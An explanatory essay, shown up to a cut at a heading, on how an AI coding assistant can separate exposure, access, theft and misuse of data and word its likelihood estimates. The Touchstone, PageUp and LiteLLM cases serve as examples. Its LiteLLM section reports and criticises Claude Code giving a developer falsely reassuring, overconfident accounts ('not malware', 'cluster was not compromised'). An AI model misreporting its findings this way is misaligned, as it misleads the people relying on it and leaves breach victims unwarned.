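# How an AI coding assistant should say whether a data breach has occurred

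## Exposure, access, theft and misuse

An AI coding assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that reads and edits a developer's code, runs commands and, where the developer allows it, inspects the servers and logs of a live service. These systems often hold personal data such as names, addresses and orders. In everyday use, a data breach is an event in which such data reaches someone with no right to it. Lawyers and security professionals define the term more strictly, but not all in the same way, so "breach" is a poor word for an assistant to use when it first reports what it has found.

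The assistant usually finds exposed data while doing something else. For example, a developer asks why product photos load slowly, and the assistant opens the storage settings and sees that anyone on the internet can read a file of customer records stored beside the photos. The assistant can make two mistakes when it tells the developer. One is false reassurance, which means saying that nothing happened when the evidence cannot support that. The other is alarmism, which means announcing a theft when the assistant knows only that the records were exposed.

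False reassurance first harms the people in the records, because nobody tells them to watch for fraud. In May 2014 the FBI warned Touchstone Medical Imaging, an American chain of scanning centres, that one of its servers was open to the public. Touchstone first claimed that the server had exposed no patient data, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In fact it had exposed the names, birth dates and in some cases social security numbers of 307,839 people. Touchstone did not tell patients until 147 days after the discovery, according to the *Resolution Agreement* it reached with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2019. The company paid $3 million without admitting liability.

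Alarmism harms the firm and everyone who depends on it. PageUp, an Australian company whose software handles job applications for many employers, disclosed an intrusion in June 2018. iTnews' *PageUp 'victimised' by disclosure laws* reported that customers suspended their use of the software because they feared that a large amount of data had been compromised. One of them, Monash University, took its recruitment system offline on 4 June and did not announce its return until 18 July, in *Update on recruitment and staff onboarding system* (2018). The intrusion was real, but much of the market reacted as if theft had been established, and investigators never found specific evidence of it.

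### Four claims and their traces

Exposure means that people with no right to the data could reach it, whether or not anyone did. Unauthorised access means that one of them opened, listed or queried it. Theft, which security writers call exfiltration, means that one of them copied it out. Misuse means that someone used or sold the stolen data, for instance for fraud or extortion.

If a criminal is selling a shop's customer list, somebody must have been able to reach the list and must have copied it. But an open setting is no evidence that anybody accessed the list, and access doesn't prove that anybody copied it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

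| Claim | Trace that bears on it | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A public-read setting; a working password in a readable file | Whether anyone came |
| Unauthorised access | A successful listing request or query from an unknown party | Whether any file's contents left |
| Theft | A completed download by someone with no right to the file | What the recipient wanted with it |
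| Misuse | Data offered for sale; a ransom demand with a genuine sample | Whether the data came from this system |

Even confirming exposure requires checking the live settings. Code that makes a storage bucket (a container for files in a cloud service) public shows what the developer intended, but an account-wide block on public access can override it.

Opening a file in cloud storage sends its bytes to the user's machine, so access and theft differ largely in how much data was sent, which the logs record. *Analyze object storage access with Lightsail bucket logs*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the relevant fields, which are the operation, the status code, the bytes sent and the total size of the file. Its example values are 2,662,992 bytes sent and a file size of 3,462,992, which in a single request would mean that about 77 per cent of the file was sent. A sample record in AWS's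 *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* has a status of 200, the code for success, and 1,048,576 bytes in both size fields, which indicates a completed download. Some programs fetch a large file in pieces, so the assistant should add up the transfers to one address before it calls a download partial.

Establishing who received the bytes is harder. AWS records a hyphen in place of a user name when a request is made without a login. On a public bucket, the hyphen is weak evidence that the requester was a stranger, because an employee who opens the file through its plain web link produces the same hyphen. The log also records only the apparent network address, and a proxy or firewall may hide the address of the machine that made the request.

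### The PageUp case

PageUp's investigation shows how much the answers to the four claims can differ. According to the notices in PageUp's *Unauthorised Activity on IT System* (2018), the company detected unusual activity on 23 May 2018 and five days later had indicators that client data might be affected. On 12 June, the intruder's entry to its systems was certain, but the company wrote only that "on the balance of probabilities" the intruder had accessed personal data.

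By 25 June one customer, the University of Queensland, was telling applicants in *PageUp security issue* (2018) that PageUp had confirmed access to personal data too, but could not say whether any of it was the university's. A claim that data was accessed therefore also needs to specify whose data and which files.

On 21 November, forensic analysts from the firm Klein & Co. concluded that the attacker had installed tools that could copy data out, but they found no specific evidence that any data had left. The tools made theft possible without proving it happened, roughly as a public setting makes data accessible without proving that anyone accessed it. They are still evidence, because someone who installs a copying tool probably means to use it, so an honest account has to mention the tools as well as the lack of proof. SecurityWeek's headline, *HR Software Firm PageUp Finds No Evidence of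 Data Theft*, omits both the tools and the word "specific", though the article quotes PageUp's statement in full.

Australian authorities treated access, theft and misuse as separate claims from the start of the PageUp incident. iTnews' *PageUp security incident shows no sign of exfiltration* quotes a joint statement in which the Australian Cyber Security Centre stressed the "significant distinction" between an offender accessing information and exfiltrating it. IDCARE, a charity that supports victims of identity crime, assessed misuse separately and thought direct identity theft unlikely.

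Alastair MacGibbon, the government's cyber security adviser, argued that a short British reporting deadline had pushed PageUp into disclosing too early, and that with more time the company could have said there was no evidence of exfiltration, iTnews reported. His argument is only partly persuasive, because the forensic conclusion arrived 182 days after detection. Applicants who had waited for it would have missed the warning about phishing emails and phone scams that, according to SecurityWeek, the authorities issued soon after the disclosure. In June, PageUp did not know enough to say that data had been stolen, but it knew enough to say that an intruder had got in and had probably seen personal data, and a notice can say that without claiming theft.

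### When the visitor is a search engine

A crawler is a program that fetches files from the web so a search engine can index them. If it finds an open customer file, the log will record a completed download by a requester without a login, the same entry a thief would leave.

If a search engine's crawler downloaded the whole file, the assistant should say that instead of calling it theft. The download fits the definition of theft, since a company with no right to the data now holds a copy, but the word would mislead a developer, who would picture a criminal. Before naming the search engine, the assistant should check that the request came from an address belonging to it, because any sender can put a crawler's name in a request.

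Exposed data can still cause harm when whoever copied it meant none. In the Touchstone case, HHS officials confirmed on 12 May 2014 that patient data was visible through a Google search. JD Supra reported that the indexed data stayed visible even after the open server went offline. People could read the records in the search results without connecting to the server, so its logs could not have counted them. Shutting down the server would not have been enough, because somebody also had to get the search engine to delete its copy.

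### What counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data that an organisation transmits, stores or otherwise processes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sorts breaches into three kinds in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A confidentiality breach is an unauthorised or accidental disclosure of data or access to it, an integrity breach is an unauthorised or accidental alteration, and an availability breach is a loss of access to the data or its destruction. The guidelines treat a personal data breach as one type of security incident,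 so an attack that disables a server holding no personal data is a security incident but not a personal data breach.

Security professionals often use a different definition. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), part of a yearly study of intrusions and leaks by the telecommunications company Verizon, counts an incident as a breach only after "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data to an unauthorised party. Of its more than 31,000 incidents, more than 22,000 met that test. The share varies widely by industry. In healthcare, 1,438 of 1,492 incidents were breaches, compared with 1,300 of 3,809 in finance and insurance. Verizon cautions that reporting rules account for some differences like these. Verizon's *VERIS Attributes*, which defines the study's terms, puts data that is only endangered or potentially exposed in a separate category, loss of possession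 or control.

The same facts can therefore be a breach under one definition and not under the other. Suppose an employee loses a USB key with unencrypted personal data, and nobody can establish whether a stranger has read it. The EDPB holds that the organisation must still notify the regulator, because it has lost the data. Verizon would not count the case, because no disclosure is confirmed. A power failure that cuts a hospital off from its patient records is also a breach to the EDPB but not to Verizon, because nothing is disclosed. If a thief copies source code with no personal data in it, the theft is a breach under Verizon's definition but not under the GDPR, whose *CHAPTER I General provisions* limits personal data to information about an identified or identifiable person.

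Exposure alone is hard to classify under the GDPR. *What is a personal data breach?*, by the Polish regulator UODO, sets three conditions that must all hold: the event concerns personal data, it results from a violation of security rules, and it leads to one of the outcomes in Article 4(12). An exposed file that nobody opened clearly meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on whether "disclosure" requires someone to have read the file. Norwegian practice suggests it does not. At the University of Agder, documents with personal data were stored in Microsoft Teams folders open to employees who didn't need them. The case summary in the EDPB's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* describes a data breach running since August 2018, when the university adopted Teams.

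An organisation can also be fined without anyone settling that question. The Norwegian Confederation of Sport left data on 3.2 million people, including 486,447 children, exposed online for 87 days while testing a cloud service. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), the Norwegian regulator knew of no unauthorised party who had exploited the error, but still fined the confederation €125,000 for poor security and for testing on real people's data without a legal basis.

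A coding assistant cannot settle such points of law or decide when the law treats a firm as aware of a breach. It can report which of the four claims the evidence supports and, if it uses the word "breach", say which definition it is using.

### The running example

The test case is an invented online shop whose storage bucket was publicly readable for 91 days. The bucket holds a 310 MB export with the records of 48,000 customers, and a configuration file with a password that still opens the shop's main database. The shop keeps access logs for 30 days, so it has none from the first 61 days, and finding no suspicious access in the remaining logs would not rule out earlier access.

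The key in the configuration file is a separate exposure. Anyone who fetched the file could have used the key to query the database directly. Those queries would be recorded in the database's own logs, if it keeps any, so an assistant that searches only the bucket's logs would miss them.

In case A, the surviving logs record no unknown visitor, so the evidence supports only exposure. Verizon would not count this as a breach, but a European regulator might well do so.

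In case B, an address that nobody has yet traced lists the bucket and then receives 2 MB of the export. That is about 0.6 per cent of the file, or roughly 310 customers if the export is plain text with records of similar length. An interrupted download, an automated scanner sampling the start of a file, or an employee previewing it from home would each leave this kind of trace. The listing also matters because it gave the visitor the name of the configuration file. If the address turns out to be a stranger's, the case meets both definitions of a breach, even though the visitor received less than 1 per cent of the export.

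In case C, an unknown address receives all 310 MB. The shop has checked it against the addresses of its staff, contractors and backup jobs and found no match. Even if the address belonged to a crawler, a full copy of the customer file would now be outside the shop's control, so the evidence supports theft, and both definitions apply. The evidence does not show whether the data has been misused. To find evidence of misuse, the shop would have to look beyond its own systems for an offer to sell the data, a ransom note, or customers who report emails that quote their real orders.

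## Sorting findings into confirmed, suspected and unknown

After an assistant has separated exposure, access, theft and misuse, it has to tell the developer how strongly the evidence supports each one. The labels "confirmed", "suspected" and "unknown" are enough for a first report.

A claim is confirmed if the assistant has inspected a record that shows it and leaves no reasonable innocent explanation. It is suspected if evidence points to it but another plausible explanation also fits. It is unknown if the evidence doesn't settle it, because the assistant has not checked, cannot check, or has checked and found nothing.

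The assistant should call a finding "confirmed" only if it can name the record it read that shows it, and "suspected" only if it can name both the evidence and the rival explanation. If something is merely possible, the assistant should list it as "unknown". For example, an open storage bucket makes theft possible, but without other evidence, whether data was stolen is unknown.

Denials have to pass the same test. "Nobody read the file" is confirmed only if the assistant has inspected a record that covers the whole period of exposure and would show if anyone had read the file. The online shop has no such record for the first 61 days, so an assistant working there can never truthfully say that nobody read it.

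Each claim gets its own label. In the shop's three cases they come out like this:

| Claim | Case A: no unknown visitor in the logs | Case B: 2 MB sent to an untraced address | Case C: all 310 MB sent to an unknown address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Unauthorised access | Unknown | Suspected | Confirmed |
| Theft | Unknown | Suspected for the 2 MB, unknown for the rest | Confirmed |
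| Misuse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Theft counts as confirmed in case C only because the shop checked addresses thoroughly. If it had checked only its office addresses, an employee working from home would still be a reasonable explanation, and the theft would count only as suspected.

People who keep statistics on incidents often put one label on the whole event. VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's yearly study, has four labels: confirmed, suspected, near miss and false positive. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), which builds on VERIS, classes an incident as "suspected" for as long as the government's cyber security unit cannot determine otherwise. An odd log entry and a missing log would get the same label. That works for counting incidents, but a developer needs to know which one she has, because she can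 investigate an odd entry but can't recover a missing log.

VERIS has a separate field for whether data got out. *Topic Specific Guidance*, a page of VERIS documentation, gives the example of a lost laptop with 16 unencrypted personal records. It marks the incident "Confirmed" and the disclosure of data "Potentially". An assistant needs to sort its claims one by one in the same way.

### Three kinds of unknown

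"Unknown" on its own doesn't tell the developer what to do next, so the assistant should add why the answer is missing.

If nobody has checked yet, there is a record that someone should read. For instance, until the assistant looks for the shop's database logs, it hasn't checked whether a stranger used the exposed password.

If a finding is unknown because the record is gone or never existed, searching the same place again won't help. The assistant should say which dates the gap covers and look for a different source, such as the hosting bill, which may show an unusual amount of outgoing data. If no other source exists, the shop has to decide what to do without an answer.

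If the assistant searched and found nothing, it should say where it looked and which dates it covered. The developer can then judge whether the search could have found anything, and decide whether to search elsewhere or stop.

Case A has all of these. The assistant has searched 30 days of bucket logs and found nothing, nobody can check the 61 days before that, and nobody has opened the database logs yet. "We don't know whether anyone accessed the data" would be true, but it would leave out that checking the database logs is the one task that could still produce an answer.

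Records can also be lost before anyone checks them. The shop's access logs keep expiring even after somebody has closed the bucket, so each day of delay removes another day of evidence. The assistant should therefore suggest copying the logs before it starts to read them.

### Observations and inferences

An observation is what a record contains, and an inference is what the assistant concludes from it. They belong in separate sentences because either can be wrong when the other is right.

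In case B, "A stranger downloaded part of the customer export" combines a log entry with a guess. The log shows only that an address received 2 MB. If the assistant reports them separately, the developer may recognise the address as her own home connection and correct the guess without doubting the log. If it combines them, she can't tell which part came from the log, so when she finds out that the sentence is wrong, she has no reason to trust the part that was right.

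Separating them also helps the assistant itself. When an explanation collapses, the observations remain and can support the next one.

### The LiteLLM case

A published conversation from the compromise of LiteLLM can be used to test these labels. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which developers install Python packages. These versions collected passwords and access keys and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

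Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, was one of the early victims. He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and published the conversation in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). The malware targeted credentials rather than customer records, but McMahon similarly had to determine whether the malicious code was there, whether it ran, and whether anything left the machine.

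At 10:58 UTC McMahon's code editor, Cursor, started an old helper program, which downloaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 six minutes after the attackers had uploaded it. The package contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. Because the file itself started Python, it kept launching copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. McMahon forced a shutdown at 11:09, and at 11:13 he asked Claude Code what had happened.

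### The denials, 11:13 to 11:40

McMahon told the assistant that he had seen thousands of Python processes running encoded commands that seemed to copy themselves. The assistant replied that it had "the full picture". It wrote that the encoded commands were "not malware" and that Python tools, including the assistant itself, ordinarily pass code along this way. It said the likely cause was a tool stuck in a loop, and it listed "No malicious indicators" under the heading "Good news".

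The assistant had examined the wrong event. Its evidence came from a shutdown at 01:36, hours before the malicious version existed. For the crash at 11:09, it had only McMahon's description, which fitted both a runaway tool and malware. Both explanations were therefore only suspected, but the assistant presented the absence of malware as confirmed.

The assistant's reason for reporting "no malicious indicators" was weak even for the 01:36 shutdown. It wrote that all the processes traced back to known programs, but the same answer listed 14 processes whose parent programs had died. A search for recently changed Python packages also finished only after the assistant gave its verdict, so the assistant should have reported that check as unfinished.

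One line in the answer was better. The assistant reported no "persistence mechanisms" (ways for malware to survive a restart) and named the places it meant, which were scheduled jobs and the Mac's startup programs. This is the right way to report a check that found nothing. The malware had created an empty file for a permanent backdoor in a different folder, and a reader could at least see that the assistant had not listed that folder.

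McMahon now typed in the first characters of the encoded command from a photo he had taken of his screen. The assistant correctly decoded them into two lines that load standard Python modules for starting other programs and making temporary files. It then concluded that the storm was "almost certainly" a Claude Code session stuck in a loop. But many harmless scripts could begin with those two lines, and so did this malware. The evidence still supported only a suspicion, so the assistant was far too confident in saying "almost certainly".

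McMahon asked the assistant to look through Claude Code's own logs. No session log covered the minutes before the crash, so the most direct test of the assistant's theory found nothing to support it. The assistant still repeated that the two lines were the start of a Claude Code command. It admitted that the forced shutdown had left no diagnostic report, correctly treating that one source as "no longer checkable", and asked McMahon what he had been running at the time.

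McMahon told it to keep investigating and said that the 01:36 shutdown was probably a separate matter. This time the assistant put together a timeline from Cursor's logs and said that an automatic Cursor update had "most likely" set off the loop. That was wrong too, but "most likely" was suitable wording for a suspicion. The timeline consisted mostly of observations, so it was still useful after the explanation proved wrong. Its 10:58 entry recorded that the helper program had downloaded LiteLLM, which turned out to be the moment of infection.

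In a later retelling, FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, McMahon writes that the assistant became "adamant that this was its own doing" and that he "wasn't buying this explanation". His doubt kept the investigation going. A developer less confident in his own judgement might well have accepted the reassuring explanation and stopped investigating.

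### The malicious file, 11:40 to 11:58

At 11:40, a search of the installed software for the encoded text found the file. The assistant said, "This is malware in the litellm PyPI package." That sentence contains two claims, that the file is malware and that it is in the litellm PyPI package, and the evidence for each is different.

The file was now confirmed to be malware. The assistant had read code that gathers private keys and passwords, encrypts them and sends them to a domain outside the LiteLLM project, which no legitimate program does. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) advises responders to separate "package present" from "likely executed". Both were confirmed on this laptop because the file's first line matched the command McMahon had seen running.

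At 11:40, the claim that the file came from PyPI was still only suspected, because somebody could have planted the file on the laptop. The assistant then found the file in the package's list of contents, which made that less plausible. At McMahon's request, it downloaded a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container, without running it, and found the same 34,628-byte file. This confirmed the claim at 11:58, and McMahon emailed PyPI. He describes the download as a last check that he wasn't about to blame the wrong package.

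The assistant also wrote that whoever uploaded the package had "almost certainly" taken over the project's publishing credentials. The strong wording had some support, because the version was on PyPI but had no matching release on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), published by the maintainers three days later, was worded more cautiously. It listed the two malicious versions as confirmed, but still called the wider attack "suspected" and said a maintainer's account "may have been compromised".

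### The stolen credentials

The same 11:40 answer contained a list headed "Credentials likely exfiltrated (assume compromised)". "Likely exfiltrated" fits the evidence well because theft was suspected but not confirmed. The code was built to send the credentials and had run, but the assistant cited no network record of anything leaving, and the transfer might have stopped when the laptop froze. "Assume compromised" is advice to McMahon to replace his keys whether or not they were stolen, not a claim about what happened.

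A few lines earlier, however, the assistant had stated as fact that the malware "collected your credentials, encrypted them" and tried to send them. It had read instructions for doing so in the code and reported them as events. The PageUp investigation faced the same problem, since finding a tool that can copy data doesn't prove that the tool copied any.

The question remains hard to settle even with a full analysis of the code. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the collecting script installs the backdoor at the end of its run, and the malware sends the data only after that script has finished. If so, a copy that got no further than creating the empty backdoor file had not yet sent anything. But thousands of copies were running, and any of them might have got further. Datadog, however, lists sending the data before installing the backdoor.

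Trend Micro sorts the campaign's effects much as the labels here do. It rates the sending of data as demonstrated and the successful use of stolen credentials as unconfirmed. The "demonstrated" rating describes what the malware does in general, so a particular laptop may not have finished sending its data. The advisory published by Openwall (2026), which credits McMahon as the reporter, uses the more cautious wording that credentials "may have been exposed".

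### The Kubernetes cluster

FutureSearch runs services on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in units called pods across a group of machines called a cluster. The malware could spread there, so McMahon asked whether it had. The assistant checked the pods, found none with the names the malware uses, and noted that the newest pod in the system's core area dated from 21 March. It concluded, "The K8s cluster was not compromised."

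The assistant could reasonably say that the malware had probably created no pods. The pod check was sound, and the malware creates pods only where it finds an access token that normally exists inside a cluster. McMahon's Mac had no such token.

But an intruder can compromise a cluster without creating anything in it, by reading the passwords and keys it stores. Trend Micro found that the malware also reads the user's Kubernetes login file and runs commands with it. In its disclosure post, FutureSearch advises other victims to review their cluster secrets for unauthorised access, and Datadog recommends searching the cluster's audit logs for it. The assistant mentions no such search in its answer. It was therefore unknown, and not yet checked, whether anyone had read the cluster's secrets, but the assistant's sentence presented their safety as confirmed.

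The assistant also weakened its own conclusion by advising McMahon to replace his Kubernetes login because the malware might have copied it. If it had, the attackers could have entered the cluster from their own machines that day or later, and a list of pods made before noon could not rule that out.

The assistant also argued that the process storm had probably crashed the malware before the Kubernetes step. Trend Micro's account makes that doubtful, because it places the Kubernetes step before the backdoor, and a backdoor file existed. Datadog, however, puts the Kubernetes step last. The assistant had found the script by then and could have checked the order there.

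### The deleted files

McMahon had also asked the assistant to confirm that it had found the malicious file. It replied that his package cache had held two copies and that "Both are now deleted." If it had looked in both places afterwards, it had confirmed that those two copies were gone. But a worried developer will take the reply to mean that the danger is over, which nobody had checked. Cursor was still set up to start the helper program, which would fetch the newest LiteLLM, and PyPI was still offering the malicious version.

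After the public warning went out, McMahon reported that he had reopened Cursor and triggered the package again. Writing as Fibonar in an online discussion of the transcript, he said he had double-clicked a document, watched the laptop start to freeze, and had to force another shutdown. It is unclear whether Cursor downloaded a new copy or used one that the clean-up had missed. A reader who works in security replied that he should have isolated the machine as soon as he suspected malware.

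The assistant had recommended clearing the whole cache in case deleting two files was not enough. But it left out the cause, which was the helper program. Until McMahon disabled that program, opening the editor could start everything again.

Deleting files also removes evidence. LiteLLM's maintainers advise victims to preserve relevant files if their security team is doing forensic work. In this case the assistant still had the file's contents in its saved output, so little was lost.

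People make the same kind of claim without an assistant's help. FutureSearch stated in its disclosure post that "no user data was leaked" but gave no evidence. The credentials on the assistant's list included database passwords, so someone who received them might have been able to reach user data. The company may have checked its database logs without saying so, but based on what it published, it is unknown whether user data was leaked.

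### The first-victim defence

McMahon himself defends the first answer. He writes that it took some scepticism to make Claude look for malice, "given how unlikely being patient zero for an undocumented attack is". He also doubted it, and says in the discussion that he asked the assistant for existing reports because he assumed he could not be the first to notice a real attack.

A LiteLLM installation is unlikely to be malicious. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week and that the malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times. Even in the week of the attack, fewer than one installation in a hundred was malicious, and in most weeks none is. An assistant that reported malware whenever it saw an encoded command would nearly always be wrong, and developers would soon ignore it.

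But the malware explanation only requires that McMahon was infected before anyone had reported the attack, not that he was the first victim. Infections that early were common on 24 March. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. If downloads came in at a steady rate, about 62,000 came before the first report. Automated build systems probably made many of those, but McMahon was not alone, because another developer in the discussion had found the attack at essentially the same time.

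A low base rate can show that malware is unlikely, but it can't confirm that malware is absent, because it comes from other people's laptops and not from records on this one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that malware causes one in a thousand process storms of this kind. "This is probably a runaway tool, but I haven't ruled out malware" is then a fair answer in all thousand cases. "This is not malware" is false in one of them, and that victim could stop looking even though strangers may have his keys.

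The assistant should also have updated its estimate of the probability of malware as the evidence came in. If a gap in Claude Code's logs was ten times as probable under malware as under a stuck session, finding one should have raised that estimate from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. Instead, the assistant became more confident that the cause was a runaway loop, calling it "likely" in the first answer and "almost certainly" the cause in the next. After the log search, it described the code as its own without any hedge. The defence therefore excuses the wrong guess at 11:13, but not the assistant's decision to present it as a finding.

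### Limits of the case

This is one conversation, published by McMahon, who took part in it and whose employer sells an AI product. He says he left it unedited apart from minor redactions, but he also omitted the detailed logs of the assistant's searches. Readers therefore see the assistant's conclusions but rarely the output behind them, and the Kubernetes verdict may have rested on checks not mentioned in the answer. His retelling isn't fully reliable either. He writes that the assistant reproduced the malware's trigger in a container, but in the transcript it downloads the package and reads the file without running it.

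PyPI's figures support the central times. LiteLLM's maintainers date the first malicious upload to 10:39. Adding PyPI's interval of 1 hour and 19 minutes gives 11:58, when McMahon sent his email. But the maintainers also write that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, and a later FutureSearch analysis uses a window of 46 minutes. Both figures must be too short, because McMahon's test download succeeded 66 minutes after version 1.82.8 was uploaded.

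It is also an unusual case. A programming error exposed the malware, and the developer refused to accept the first explanation. Someone who believed "not malware" would have had no discovery to publish, and nobody publishes the many conversations in which that answer was correct. Measuring how often such denials are wrong therefore requires tests on many cases, not one transcript. Retellings can also leave out the denials. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, quoted the 11:58 confirmation but didn't mention the earlier denials. The transcript gives the Claude Code version (2.1.81) but not the language model, so an outsider cannot rerun the case on the same system.

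## Words and numbers for likelihood

The label "suspected" covers everything from a weak hint to near proof, so the assistant also has to say how likely a breach is. Intelligence analysts have argued for decades about how to express likelihood, and much of the argument goes back to Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Kent worked with the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body that reviewed formal forecasts for senior American officials.

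Kent begins with an officer describing aerial photographs. The officer first says that a certain spot has a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The camera recorded it, so he can state it as fact. He then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Only military aircraft are parked there and the buildings resemble those of known bases. Kent reckons this evidence makes about 90 per cent of the case. Finally, the officer says that the foreign government could lengthen the runways and that it is possible it will. No photograph can settle that, because the government may not have decided yet.

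A coding assistant has a similar mixture in Case B. The log records the transfer, but the assistant can only estimate who received the records, and the log doesn't show what a stranger would do with them.

Kent had learned that people can agree on the words for an estimate and still mean different odds by them. In March 1951 the Board approved a forecast that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent, although they had all worked on the sentence and agreed to it.

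With a colleague, Max Foster, he drew up a scale. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but gave up because their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. The second version started from the numbers and had five steps:

- almost certain: 93 per cent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 per cent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 per cent, give or take about 10
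- probably not: 30 per cent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 per cent, give or take about 5

Claude Code told McMahon that a stuck session was "almost certainly" the cause of his crash, which on this scale means a probability of at least 87 per cent. It based this claim on two common lines of code.

Kent left "possible" off the scale because he wanted analysts to reserve it for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they cannot estimate. He also wanted them never to strengthen it with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". An assistant that labels such events "unknown" follows nearly the same rule.

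### The official scales

The American and British governments now each have a seven-step scale for likelihood. The American one is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that analysts know as ICD 203. The British one, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

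| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
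| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |

An analyst who puts the chance of a theft at 40 per cent would call it "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A shop owner would probably go home if she read "unlikely" but stay at her desk if she read "realistic possibility". The British phrase also adds an adjective to "possibility", which Kent had forbidden. The British scale has no word for a chance of exactly 50 per cent.

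The UK government warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" implies a judgement without making clear what it is. In the US, ODNI forbids analysts to state a likelihood in the same sentence as a level of confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence.

### How people read the words

A scale helps only if readers understand its words as the writer does. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies in which students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers put numbers on 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between groups.

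They also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If people read "likely" as 66 per cent, which is 34 points short of certainty, they should read "very likely" as about 83. The rule holds up well in a newer collection. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies into average readings for 115 phrases, and "very likely" averaged 85. Some of their figures for phrases an assistant might write are below, and they are approximate because some of the original studies gave ranges or seven-point ratings that had to be converted into percentages.

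| Phrase | Average reading | Number of ratings | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 782 | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 85% | 1,079 | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66% | 2,227 | 55–80% |
| May | 50% | 27 | None |
| Possible | 46% | 2,663 | None |
| Can't rule out entirely | 37% | 27 | None |
| Unlikely | 20% | 1,752 | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 12% | 1,304 | 5–20% |

An assistant that writes "I can't rule out theft" to be scrupulous may cause more alarm than it intends. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reprints a text box that American analysts began adding to their forecasts around 2005, which reserves phrases like "can't rule out" for unlikely or remote events that would be serious enough to mention. Ordinary readers seem to take the phrase to mean a chance of more than one in three, though only 27 ratings support that figure.

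Averages also hide disagreement between individuals. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least 50 per cent and another who takes it to mean at least 75. Each may use the word consistently for years without noticing the difference. Still, "likely" is among the safer choices. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, found satisfactory agreement on "likely" and "probable", but none on "possible" or many verb forms.

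"Possible" is the worst of the common words for expressing likelihood. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises research showing that readers' estimates of what it means cluster near zero and near 50 per cent, so the average describes few readers. If an assistant tells two developers that data theft is possible, one may think it almost certainly didn't happen and the other that the chances are about even.

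People give less precise numbers for "unlikely" than for "likely", according to earlier work reviewed by Petridis and colleagues. They also read "unlikely" as further from 50 per cent. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that most positive expressions lie closer to 50 per cent than their negatives do. In the human figures that Petridis and colleagues use, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, rather than the 100 expected if the two were symmetrical.

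The average reader infers a chance of theft 15 percentage points higher from "it is likely that nobody stole the data" than from "it is unlikely that anyone stole the data", so an assistant's choice between these reassuring sentences matters. The difference may be partly due to where each word directs attention. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* describes positive expressions, such as "likely", as pointing to the event happening and negative ones, such as "unlikely", as pointing to its not happening.

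"Unlikely" is also a problem on the official scales. An American analyst may use it for a 40 per cent chance, while the average reader takes it to mean 20 per cent. Using it that way about a possible theft of customer records would falsely reassure the reader, even though the writer followed the rules.

### Why "breach" changes the number

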